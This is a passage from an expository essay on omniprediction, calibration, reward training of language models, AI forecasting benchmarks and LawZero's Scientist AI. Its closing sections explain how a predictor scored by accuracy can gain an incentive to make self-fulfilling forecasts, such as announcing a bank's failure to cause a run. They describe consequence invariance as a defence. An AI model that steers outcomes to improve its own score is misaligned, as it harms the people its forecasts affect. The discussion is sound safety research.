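The figure for multicalibration comes from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which proves that no method can do better when there are many groups. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved the bound in the third row. Checking that it rains on 60 percent of the days with a 60 percent forecast requires many such days, so a calibrated predictor has to stick to a few distinct forecasts. But a multiaccurate predictor may need many distinct forecasts to follow how the chance of rain varies, so a predictor that has to be both must compromise. In Gibbs and Tibshirani's tests on simulated data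 and sales figures, methods that aimed at these stricter properties also made worse forecasts for users than methods that aimed at omniprediction directly.

Okoroafor and colleagues avoided the compromise by requiring a weaker form of calibration. A walker with a threshold of two thirds acts the same on a forecast of 70 percent as on one of 90 percent. She isn't harmed if the first is slightly too high and the second slightly too low, provided the forecasts above two thirds are right on average. Ensuring this for every threshold is enough, and it takes much less data than checking every forecast value.

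Their predictor made some of its forecasts at random, so two identical patients could receive different ones. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness without increasing the data needed by more than logarithmic factors. Making the random choices once in advance isn't enough, because it can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated. Suppose dry days, when it never rains, and wet days, when it always does, are equally common. A forecaster who can only say 1/3 or 2/3 is perfectly calibrated if she says 1/3 with probability 2/3 on dry days and probability 1/3 on wet days, and says 2/3 the rest of the time. If she has to fix one forecast for each type of day, her average calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method permits a narrower range of forecasts for the kinds of case that have appeared more often in the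 data, so chance has little effect on the forecasts for common cases.

These results strongly support the view that agents can predict first and decide later. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, write that omniprediction "effectively decouples the tasks of prediction and action". For a single yes-or-no question, training a predictor without knowing the goal takes almost no extra data.

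### Computation and memory

Enough data doesn't help a limited predictor if finding the right forecasts takes too long. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved that an efficient method for finding a multiaccurate predictor can be turned into an efficient method for finding a rule as good as the best in a class, and vice versa.

The conversion has to use the method many times, because a single multiaccurate predictor may be worthless. Suppose the task is to predict the third of three coin tosses from a record of all three, and the benchmark rules can use only the number of heads. A predictor that copies the first coin is perfectly multiaccurate, since no rule based only on the number of heads can distinguish the first coin from the third. But it is right only half the time, whereas guessing whichever side came up more often is right 75 percent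 of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues' algorithm obtains one multiaccurate predictor after another, changing the data each time to avoid repeating the same useless predictions, and then combines them. The combined predictor is also calibrated and serves as an omnipredictor.

So serving many goals isn't a fundamentally harder computation than serving one, but serving even one can be very hard. Hu and colleagues note that finding the best straight line for separating cases, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

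The predictor must also store what it learns, which was the whole difficulty in the one-bit example. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it must store when the benchmark rules are weighted sums of the measurements. With 1,000 measurements of each patient and one illness to predict, a single weighted sum, with a rising curve that turns it into a probability, can match the best benchmark for every loss in a broad family. Earlier methods used about 1/ε² weighted sums for an error of ε, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. With K possible diagnoses, K − 1 weighted sums are always enough, and in the worst case all of them are needed unless there are fewer than K − 1 measurements.

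Their family of losses is the kind used in linear and logistic regression, where the action is the benchmark's weighted sum and the loss varies smoothly with it. It doesn't include the two doctors' choices about whom to treat, which required more than one weighted sum. Bateni and colleagues also prove that a suitable predictor exists, but they don't give a method for finding it that is fast in general.

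### Checking a forecaster

A user who didn't build the predictor may want to know whether to trust it. Hu and Wu propose measuring the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from having the forecasts corrected. This measure is appealing because it doesn't require guessing who the users are. But *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* points out that no finite number of past forecasts and outcomes is enough to estimate it. The gain can be estimated if corrections must keep the forecasts in the same order, as common recalibration methods do.

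Another approach is to use a more forgiving measure of calibration, which treats nearly equal forecasts as the same. Suppose a forecaster says 49.9 percent whenever it is going to rain and 50.1 percent whenever it isn't. On this measure she is almost perfectly calibrated, since it rains about half the time when she says "about 50 percent". But a walker with a threshold of exactly one half will be wrong every day. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that adding a little random noise to the forecasts solves the problem. The walker is then right about half the time, as a forecast of 50 percent would lead her to expect.

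### One question at a time

Omniprediction doesn't solve the one-bit problem, because the event to predict is already fixed. Every user of an omnipredictor cares about the same event, such as whether a patient has a disease, and users differ only in how much they mind each kind of error. The agent with one bit of memory had to choose which of two events to predict.

She could treat the pair as a single question with four possible answers, but the number of examples needed rises quickly with the number of answers. Hu and colleagues' method for k possible outcomes needs about 1/ε^(k+1) examples. With an error of 0.1, that is about 100,000 examples for four outcomes and 100 billion for ten. Twenty yes-or-no facts combined this way would have more than a million possible outcomes. Some of this growth is unavoidable for methods that rely on calibration, though Bateni and colleagues' method needs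 fewer examples for a narrower family of losses. No known method lets one predictor serve every decision about everything, so its designers still have to choose which questions to prepare for.

Questions with numerical answers raise a similar problem. Gopalan and colleagues' first paper gives the example of a quantity that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45), minimizes expected squared error, while the median, 0.83, minimizes expected absolute error. Neither number can be calculated from the other, so a predictor that stores only one of them can't serve people who need the other.

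The strength of the guarantee also depends on the benchmark class. If every rule in the class ignores the barometer, an omnipredictor for that class may ignore it too. Its users may then do much worse than they could, and some may lose more than others. A larger class gives a stronger guarantee but requires more data.

Finally, the theorems assume that the examples come from a fixed source and that a user's action changes her loss but not the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but a doctor's treatment affects whether the patient recovers. Hospital records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so forecasts of recovery learned from them reflect past doctors' choices, and a new doctor who acts on these forecasts may get different results. The assumption also fails when the forecast itself changes the outcome.

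### Models fitted to one purpose

When designers know the goal, they can save effort by fitting the model to it. Suppose a delivery firm chooses each day between a bridge and a tunnel. The tunnel always takes 40 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes in light traffic, 25 in medium and 90 in heavy, and all three are equally common. The firm's model of bridge travel time has to be a straight line, so each step up in traffic adds the same number of minutes.

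| Traffic | Actual minutes | Most accurate line | Line fitted to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Heavy | 90 | 80 | 50 |

The line with the lowest squared error sends the van through the tunnel in medium traffic, which wastes 15 minutes. The other line has nearly three times the squared error but leads to the right choice every day. Researchers call the usual method "predict, then optimise". In "decision-focused learning", they instead train a model on the quality of the resulting choices.

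The saving depends on the goal staying the same. A second firm whose alternative to the bridge takes 60 minutes would choose correctly in all three conditions if it used the most accurate line. With the line fitted to the first firm's choice, it would send its van over the bridge in heavy traffic and lose 30 minutes. A model that stored a separate time for each traffic level would serve both firms, but it would need one more number.

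Reinforcement learning has a similar idea called value equivalence. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of goals and plans if they give each plan the same value under each goal, even if they differ in other ways. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and video games, used a model of this kind. DeepMind trained it to predict rewards, who would win and which moves its own search would choose, but not what the board or screen would look like. Such a model can leave out details like the colour of the background. As designers add goals and plans to the set, though, fewer models give the right value to all of them, and if the set is rich enough, only a full description of the environment does.

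### What an agent with many goals has to know

We can also reason in the other direction, from an agent's success to what it must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who watches an agent pursue enough different goals can reconstruct a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as visiting one place and then another, and can include alternatives. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

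Suppose a researcher wants to use this reconstruction to find out how often a lever pays out. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first and succeed if the lever pays at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button first and succeed if the lever pays more than k times. If the true chance of a payout is 0.3, a perfect agent will press blue when k is 29 or less and red when k is 30 or more. The researcher raises k until the agent switches buttons, then divides that k by 100. This gives her an estimate of the probability from the agent's first move at each k, without inspecting its internals or waiting for the lever to be pulled.

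For a true probability P, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.3, an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible success on goals of 101 steps reveals P to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10 percent reveals P to within 0.21 on goals of 101 steps, and to within 0.02 on goals of 10,001 steps. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue very long goals.

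Earlier, Maya's and Tom's choices didn't reveal their beliefs because those choices depended only on the product of probability and utility. Here the researcher sets the goal, so the probability is the only unknown. The theorem is also about the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. An agent that acted on false beliefs would fail at some of the goals and so wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

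Those conditions are demanding. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to observe every state and reach any state from any other. The agent must also make the same choice whenever it is in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. However, a randomising agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success, and the reconstruction from its choices is less accurate. Cifuentes also proved that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

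Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The reconstructed probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. They also point out that an agent may not use the model encoded in its choices to plan, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has separate parts for predicting and deciding.

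A limited agent can also get by without knowing about rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 tries, the probability reconstructed from the 90 percent agent with goals of 101 steps is guaranteed only to be within 0.005 of the true value, a margin about five times the probability itself. The agent may have learned nothing about the event, so an engineer who extracted its model to forecast accidents might find them missing.

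## What systems trained to predict can do

Language models are the best test so far of how capable a predictor can be, because developers train them to predict text before training them to earn rewards. People often confuse two claims about the results. The first is that prediction supplies most of these systems' knowledge. The second is that prediction is enough, so a system could do as well without any reward training or freedom to search. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, just as a medical student who has learned every textbook may still be slow to work out which page applies to her patient.

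### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, it goes through a very large collection of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training improves its logarithmic score on the tokens that actually came next. The probability it gives to a whole text is a product:

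p(text) = p(first token) × p(second given first) × p(third given first two) × …

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a mathematics problem, a base model writes whatever tends to follow such problems, which may be a good solution, a bad one or something else.

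When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks the final results. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a standard method, subtracts that average from each answer's reward. It then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong answers less likely, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 respectively before rescaling.

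The program checks only the final result, but training affects every step that led to it. If the correct answers tended to include checking the arithmetic, the model will check its arithmetic more often. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3 for the base model.

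This reward is the same for correct answers of any length, so developers who want shorter answers have to add a limit or the kind of penalty for thinking that Gwern described.

### When reward produces thinking

Thinking brings no reward by itself, so it is not obvious why reward should encourage it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) answers this with a simple model. An agent has a position in the world, s, and a thought state, τ. At each step it can take an ordinary action, which may change s and bring a reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a later reward by γ, a number below 1.

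They prove that the best possible agent never thinks. If it thought for k steps before acting, it would get only γ^k times what it could get by acting that way immediately. Training can still lead an imperfect agent to think, but only if

γ × v(s, new τ) > value of every ordinary action

where v is the total reward the agent can expect, allowing for delay. So thinking pays only if the agent already behaves better in the new thought state than in its present one.

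Suppose an agent is in a corridor five steps from a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent walks away from the reward in thought state 0 and towards it in thought state 1. Thinking, which switches it to thought state 1, takes one step, so thinking and then walking is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Staying in thought state 0 is worth nothing, so training first teaches the agent to think. Later it learns to walk towards the reward in thought state 0 too, which is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and it stops thinking. In Hanna and Corrado's own corridor of ten positions, the agent thought before walking after one round of training, and no longer thought at all after ten.

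In this model, an agent could also learn to think longer about harder questions. Suppose its chance of a correct answer is 20 percent with no thought, and 50, 70 and 75 percent after one, two and three thoughts. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per thought, answering at each of these points is worth 0.20, 0.45, 0.57 and 0.55, so the agent should stop after two thoughts. If one thought would raise its chance on an easy question from 95 to 99 percent, it should answer at once, since 0.9 × 0.99 is about 0.89, which is less than 0.95. The agent learns to respond to the value of computation by trial and error, so it doesn't have to calculate that value.

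Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to give the total immediately, none was right more than 7.2 percent of the time. When the question included the running totals, so that only the last addition remained, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 percent. This suggests that reward training would lead the models to write running totals themselves. But the researchers supplied correct totals, and a model that made mistakes in its own would gain less.

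Hanna and Corrado's last experiment separates the contributions of prediction and reward. An agent on a five-by-five grid can either move or output a "thought", one of the letters A, B and C, which has no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate another agent that output A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left. They next rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a sequence it had never had to complete. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. Thoughts made up about 30 percent of its steps at first and later about 15 percent, which is roughly two thoughts on the shortest route.

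An agent that had learned by imitation but couldn't output letters also made progress, though much more slowly. Agents that skipped the imitation stage learned nothing, because they never came across the reward. In this small world, the agent learned its skills by imitation and then learned from reward when to use them.

### Many attempts at the same problem

If reward training mostly brings out skills a model already has, the base model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

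The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30 percent of attempts and another on 2 percent, while a reward-trained model solves the first on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16 percent and the trained model 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

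Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on six sets of mathematics problems. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the model's success with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while its success with 256 attempts fell. Tests in programming and visual reasoning gave similar results, though most of those models had already had some training to follow instructions.

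A model can guess the right number by luck in so many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning.

Another kind of training, distillation, did extend what a model could solve. In distillation, a student model learns to predict the text of solutions written by a stronger teacher model. The teacher here was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it by reward. The student could learn from good reasoning without exploring for itself because the teacher had already explored, so the result doesn't clearly support the claim that prediction is enough.

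### Better answers without further training

A program can sample more selectively from the base model instead of making hundreds of attempts. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of every possible answer to a power α, usually 4, and then rescale. This shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 0.4. The second leads to three, each with a probability of 0.2. Ordinary sampling chooses the second opening 60 percent of the time. With α at 2, power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer. The first opening then has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling chooses the first 57 percent of the time. Low-temperature sampling, a simpler method, sharpens only the choice of the next token. It weights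 the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², so it favours the second even more than ordinary sampling does.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point in the answer and rewrites everything after it. It keeps either the old version or the new one, usually the one with the higher probability under the base model. It does this rewriting and choosing ten times for each block, and writes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

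The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with one final answer. The reward training used only mathematics problems.

| Model and subject | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
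| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

In the first row, reward training added 28.9 points and power sampling added 25.2, but low-temperature sampling alone added 19.4. A third model scored 73 percent in programming with power sampling. Reward training evidently harmed that model's programming, lowering its score from 21 percent to 13 percent.

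### Whether sampling is a way of choosing thoughts

Power sampling doesn't change the base model, but its results don't come from prediction alone. The program also steers, because it keeps some lines of reasoning and discards others based on where they lead. Karan and Du themselves describe an "implicit bias towards planning". The program steers towards text to which the model assigns high probability, and it doesn't use an answer key. However, the researchers chose α = 4 because it worked best on reasoning problems, so that setting carries a little information about the goal.

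The program can also choose where to use more computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power sampling differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain. The paper's version rewrites mostly around those points and skips passages where the next token is almost certain. This is a simple kind of metareasoning that requires only the model's own probabilities.

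Steering towards probable text works only if probable text tends to be correct. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not hold on AIME problems, which are harder than the ones Karan and Du used. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, but always taking the most probable next token gave 13.3 percent, and reward training gave 22.9. With the larger Qwen3-8B, power sampling did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. It also roughly doubled the share of answers ending in repetition, to 13 percent, compared with ordinary sampling. Repetition is very easy to predict, so a method that favours predictable text probably encourages it.

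Even on easier problems, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reward training in Zhang and colleagues' tests. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less room for improvement. Speed is now less of an obstacle, because *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a sampling method that is 7 to 40 times faster than the original and about as accurate.

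### What reward training adds

To locate the effect of reward training, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the reward-trained model side by side. The base model generated the answer, but wherever the two models differed on the most probable next token, the program used the reward-trained model's most probable token. These substitutions made up only about 4 percent of tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from reward training.

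| Method | AIME problems solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the reward-trained model's favourite wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

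The reward-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and copying that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The rest depended on later choices. Most of the borrowed tokens that the researchers examined were ordinary words, not signs of reflection such as "Wait", and inserting "Wait" by rule did more harm than good. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so borrowing four percent of them means about 250 choices per answer, each of which affects everything the base model writes afterwards.

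With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the reward-trained model 61.4 percent. This supports the claim that prediction supplies most of the knowledge, but someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the 256. When Zhang and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, the base model got 16.7 percent of the 120 problems right, although it had found the correct answer at least once for 30 percent of them. Even with 16 attempts and a vote, it did worse than the reward-trained model did with one attempt.

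Other experiments also suggest that reward training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a model failed before reward training and solved after it. The base version solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format, though longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that base models already have the reasoning methods and further training teaches them when to use each one.

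Reward training might not go beyond the base model's abilities, because it can make a correct answer more likely only after the model has written one. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1 percent chance of containing a correct one, and if none is correct, the model learns nothing from the problem. But a model that has learned from easier problems may start to succeed at harder ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the disagreement and cites the study *ProRL*, which argues that prolonged reward training let a model solve some problems that a base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

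The case that reward training adds new abilities is stronger when a model can look things up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. On one group of questions, an agent trained with rewards became able to solve five new questions and lost the ability to solve one. An agent trained to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems gained three and lost seven. These numbers are small, and some of the changes may be due to chance, but the results fit Gwern's argument that a system learns to gather information by doing it.

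Whether an ability is "already in" the base model also matters less as problems get longer. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct choices in a row. A base model that gets each choice right half the time will produce the proof about once in a million attempts, while a reward-trained model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts. Reward training can therefore make a model useful for such proofs even if it teaches the model no new facts.

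### The strongest systems of late 2026

The direct comparisons between base and reward-trained models all use small open models. Zhang and colleagues describe reward training as the standard way to turn a base model into a strong mathematical reasoner, so the leading systems' results can't show how well those systems would do if trained only to predict.

Most leading systems also have a setting that controls how much they think. In October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch* tested five systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, another was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, and a third combined five models from three companies. All five systems ran inside harnesses, programs that organise a model's work on a problem. A user who chooses the effort setting decides how much computation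 an answer is worth, as does the user who buys computing time for her own question.

The record of these systems supports the claim that prediction supplies most of the knowledge, since reward training seems to add little to what small base models can eventually do. It doesn't support the claim that prediction is enough, but it doesn't rule that claim out either, because developers have had little reason to test how far a very large base model could get with better sampling.

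### Forecasting with and without search

Forecasting real events tests prediction more directly than mathematics does, because the system has to give a probability, which a proper scoring rule can grade. It also shows how much forecasts depend on search, since a model without search has no information about events after its training data ends.

A person could supply the missing news, as Karnofsky suggested for his tool, so it matters whether the system also has to choose what to read. *FutureSim* (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by replaying past events in order. The model forecast much better when it had access to new articles every day than when it had only articles from before the first day. It also did better when it could search repeatedly just before a question's answer became known than when it could make only one query at that point.

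Without new articles, the model kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident. Its Brier skill score, which compares its errors with a baseline's, eventually fell below zero. Going over the same evidence again wouldn't make a perfect Bayesian more confident on average, but it may make a real predictor more confident, and then extra thinking makes its forecasts worse. A single query also led to a very negative score. Choosing what to read next based on what it had already found seems to have helped the model judge how confident it should be.

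Results from forecasting tournaments also suggest that search helps, but that the quality of the model matters more. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots using more sources of research tended to score higher in a tournament in autumn 2025. The correlation was 0.42, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores, and bots with more sources may also have been better in other ways. The best five bots with scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through its research, scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without them. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold raised scores by about as much as nine months of model improvement.

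### The comparison with expert forecasters

By late 2026, the best forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare bots with professional forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the leading bots as a team against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

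| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Individually, four of the ten Pros still ranked above every bot.

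The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

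Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute compared improving systems with a fixed human record. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots compete in the same season.

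Another objection is that systems receive the current market price for some of these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None did reliably better after allowing for luck, which would let about 26 of 527 pass a test at the 5% level. A market price combines many people's research, so a system can score well on these questions by relying on their searches instead of doing its own.

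Cassi AI's system makes many choices of its own. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, selects recent and relevant results and passes them to several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, most such systems are leading general models with a similar scaffold. They are strong evidence that a system can reach expert accuracy when its choices serve only a forecast, but not that it can do so without making choices or without using a model trained by reward.

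Ordinary forecasting questions also leave out much of what a decision-maker needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists conditional forecasts as one of the remaining challenges. An example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A planner needs such a forecast for every option it considers. These forecasts are harder to grade than ordinary ones because only one party wins, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the other had won.

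## Whether choosing thoughts leads to goals about the world

A predictor that chooses its thoughts to improve its forecasts already has accuracy as an internal goal. Whether that goal is harmless depends on what the predictor forecasts. A forecaster can't affect tomorrow's weather by predicting it, but she can affect a bank by predicting whether it will fail, because depositors may read her forecast. She might then come to prefer some outcomes simply because they make her forecasts more accurate.

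The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a predictor without such preferences, which he calls the Scientist AI. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the design to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but contain no preference for any result.

### Intelligence without goals

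Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They expect that removing any one of the three parts of agency would make a system much less dangerous. They want the Scientist AI to have plenty of intelligence, few affordances and hardly any goals.

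By this definition, choosing thoughts to improve accuracy doesn't make a system goal-directed, since it may still have no preference between rain and sun. The design is meant to prevent such preferences by controlling what the system learns from and how developers grade it.

Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or get something done, so a model that predicts the text well also learns how people pursue goals. LawZero plans to rewrite the data before training, a step it calls contextualisation. Measurements, proofs and program outputs stay as plain facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. If the internet filled with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people who write them but nothing new about the Earth.

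Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Before the announcement, the drug had a 30 percent chance of working. The company would make the announcement 95 percent of the time if the drug worked and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, the announcement raises the chance that the drug works to only 34 percent. A system that predicts text should expect the company to praise its drug, but a system that predicts facts should put the chance that the drug works at 34 percent, even after processing a hundred copies of the press release.

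On many subjects, the rewritten data contain few plain facts, so the system needs another way to learn what is true. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, training requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim and give it a probability. This assumes that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning even where nobody has checked X. When a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he said the meaning of such statements could drift.

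### An estimator and a generator

The Scientist AI divides its reasoning between an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and directs attention to whatever seems relevant. For a hard theorem, the generator might propose a proof sketch. The estimator then estimates how likely each step is to be right and how far the sketch supports the theorem. In their technical paper, Bengio and colleagues call these parts the Predictor and the Explainer.

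This separates choosing thoughts from judging them. Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only from the estimator. They allow the generator to sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator can reject them. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

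### A forecast that causes a bank run

Neutral judgement is hardest to define when a forecast changes what it predicts, a situation researchers call performative prediction. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank if a trusted forecaster puts its chance of failure at 20 percent or less, and rush to withdraw it if she announces a higher number. The bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if they leave their money in and a 99 percent chance if they rush to withdraw it.

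| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 5% | −0.29 |
| 50% | 99% | −0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.06 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 percent and 99 percent, would be accurate once announced. The second gets a better score because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore announce 99 percent, even though this will almost certainly make the bank fail. The logarithmic score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event, and here it gives her an unintended preference for the bank to fail.

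LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which a footballer on Brazil's team predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes sure of it by playing badly.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero's answer is a training rule called consequence invariance, under which training never gives the estimator information about the effects of its own predictions. Developers grade the estimator against a fixed collection of past records. Whether a bank failed in 2008 doesn't depend on what the estimator outputs today, so the estimator can't improve its grade by causing a panic.

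The rule excludes reinforcement learning from events in the world. It also stops developers from choosing between versions of the system by their accuracy after release, since that would favour a version that ruined banks. Bengio adds that training mustn't reward anticipated effects either. A system with a good model of the world could work out how a biased forecast would make its later forecasts easier, and training that scored those later forecasts would encourage the bias.

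The estimator may still learn to predict the effects of forecasts, including its own. It can answer "would this announcement cause a run?" like any other factual question, as long as training doesn't favour answers for their effects.

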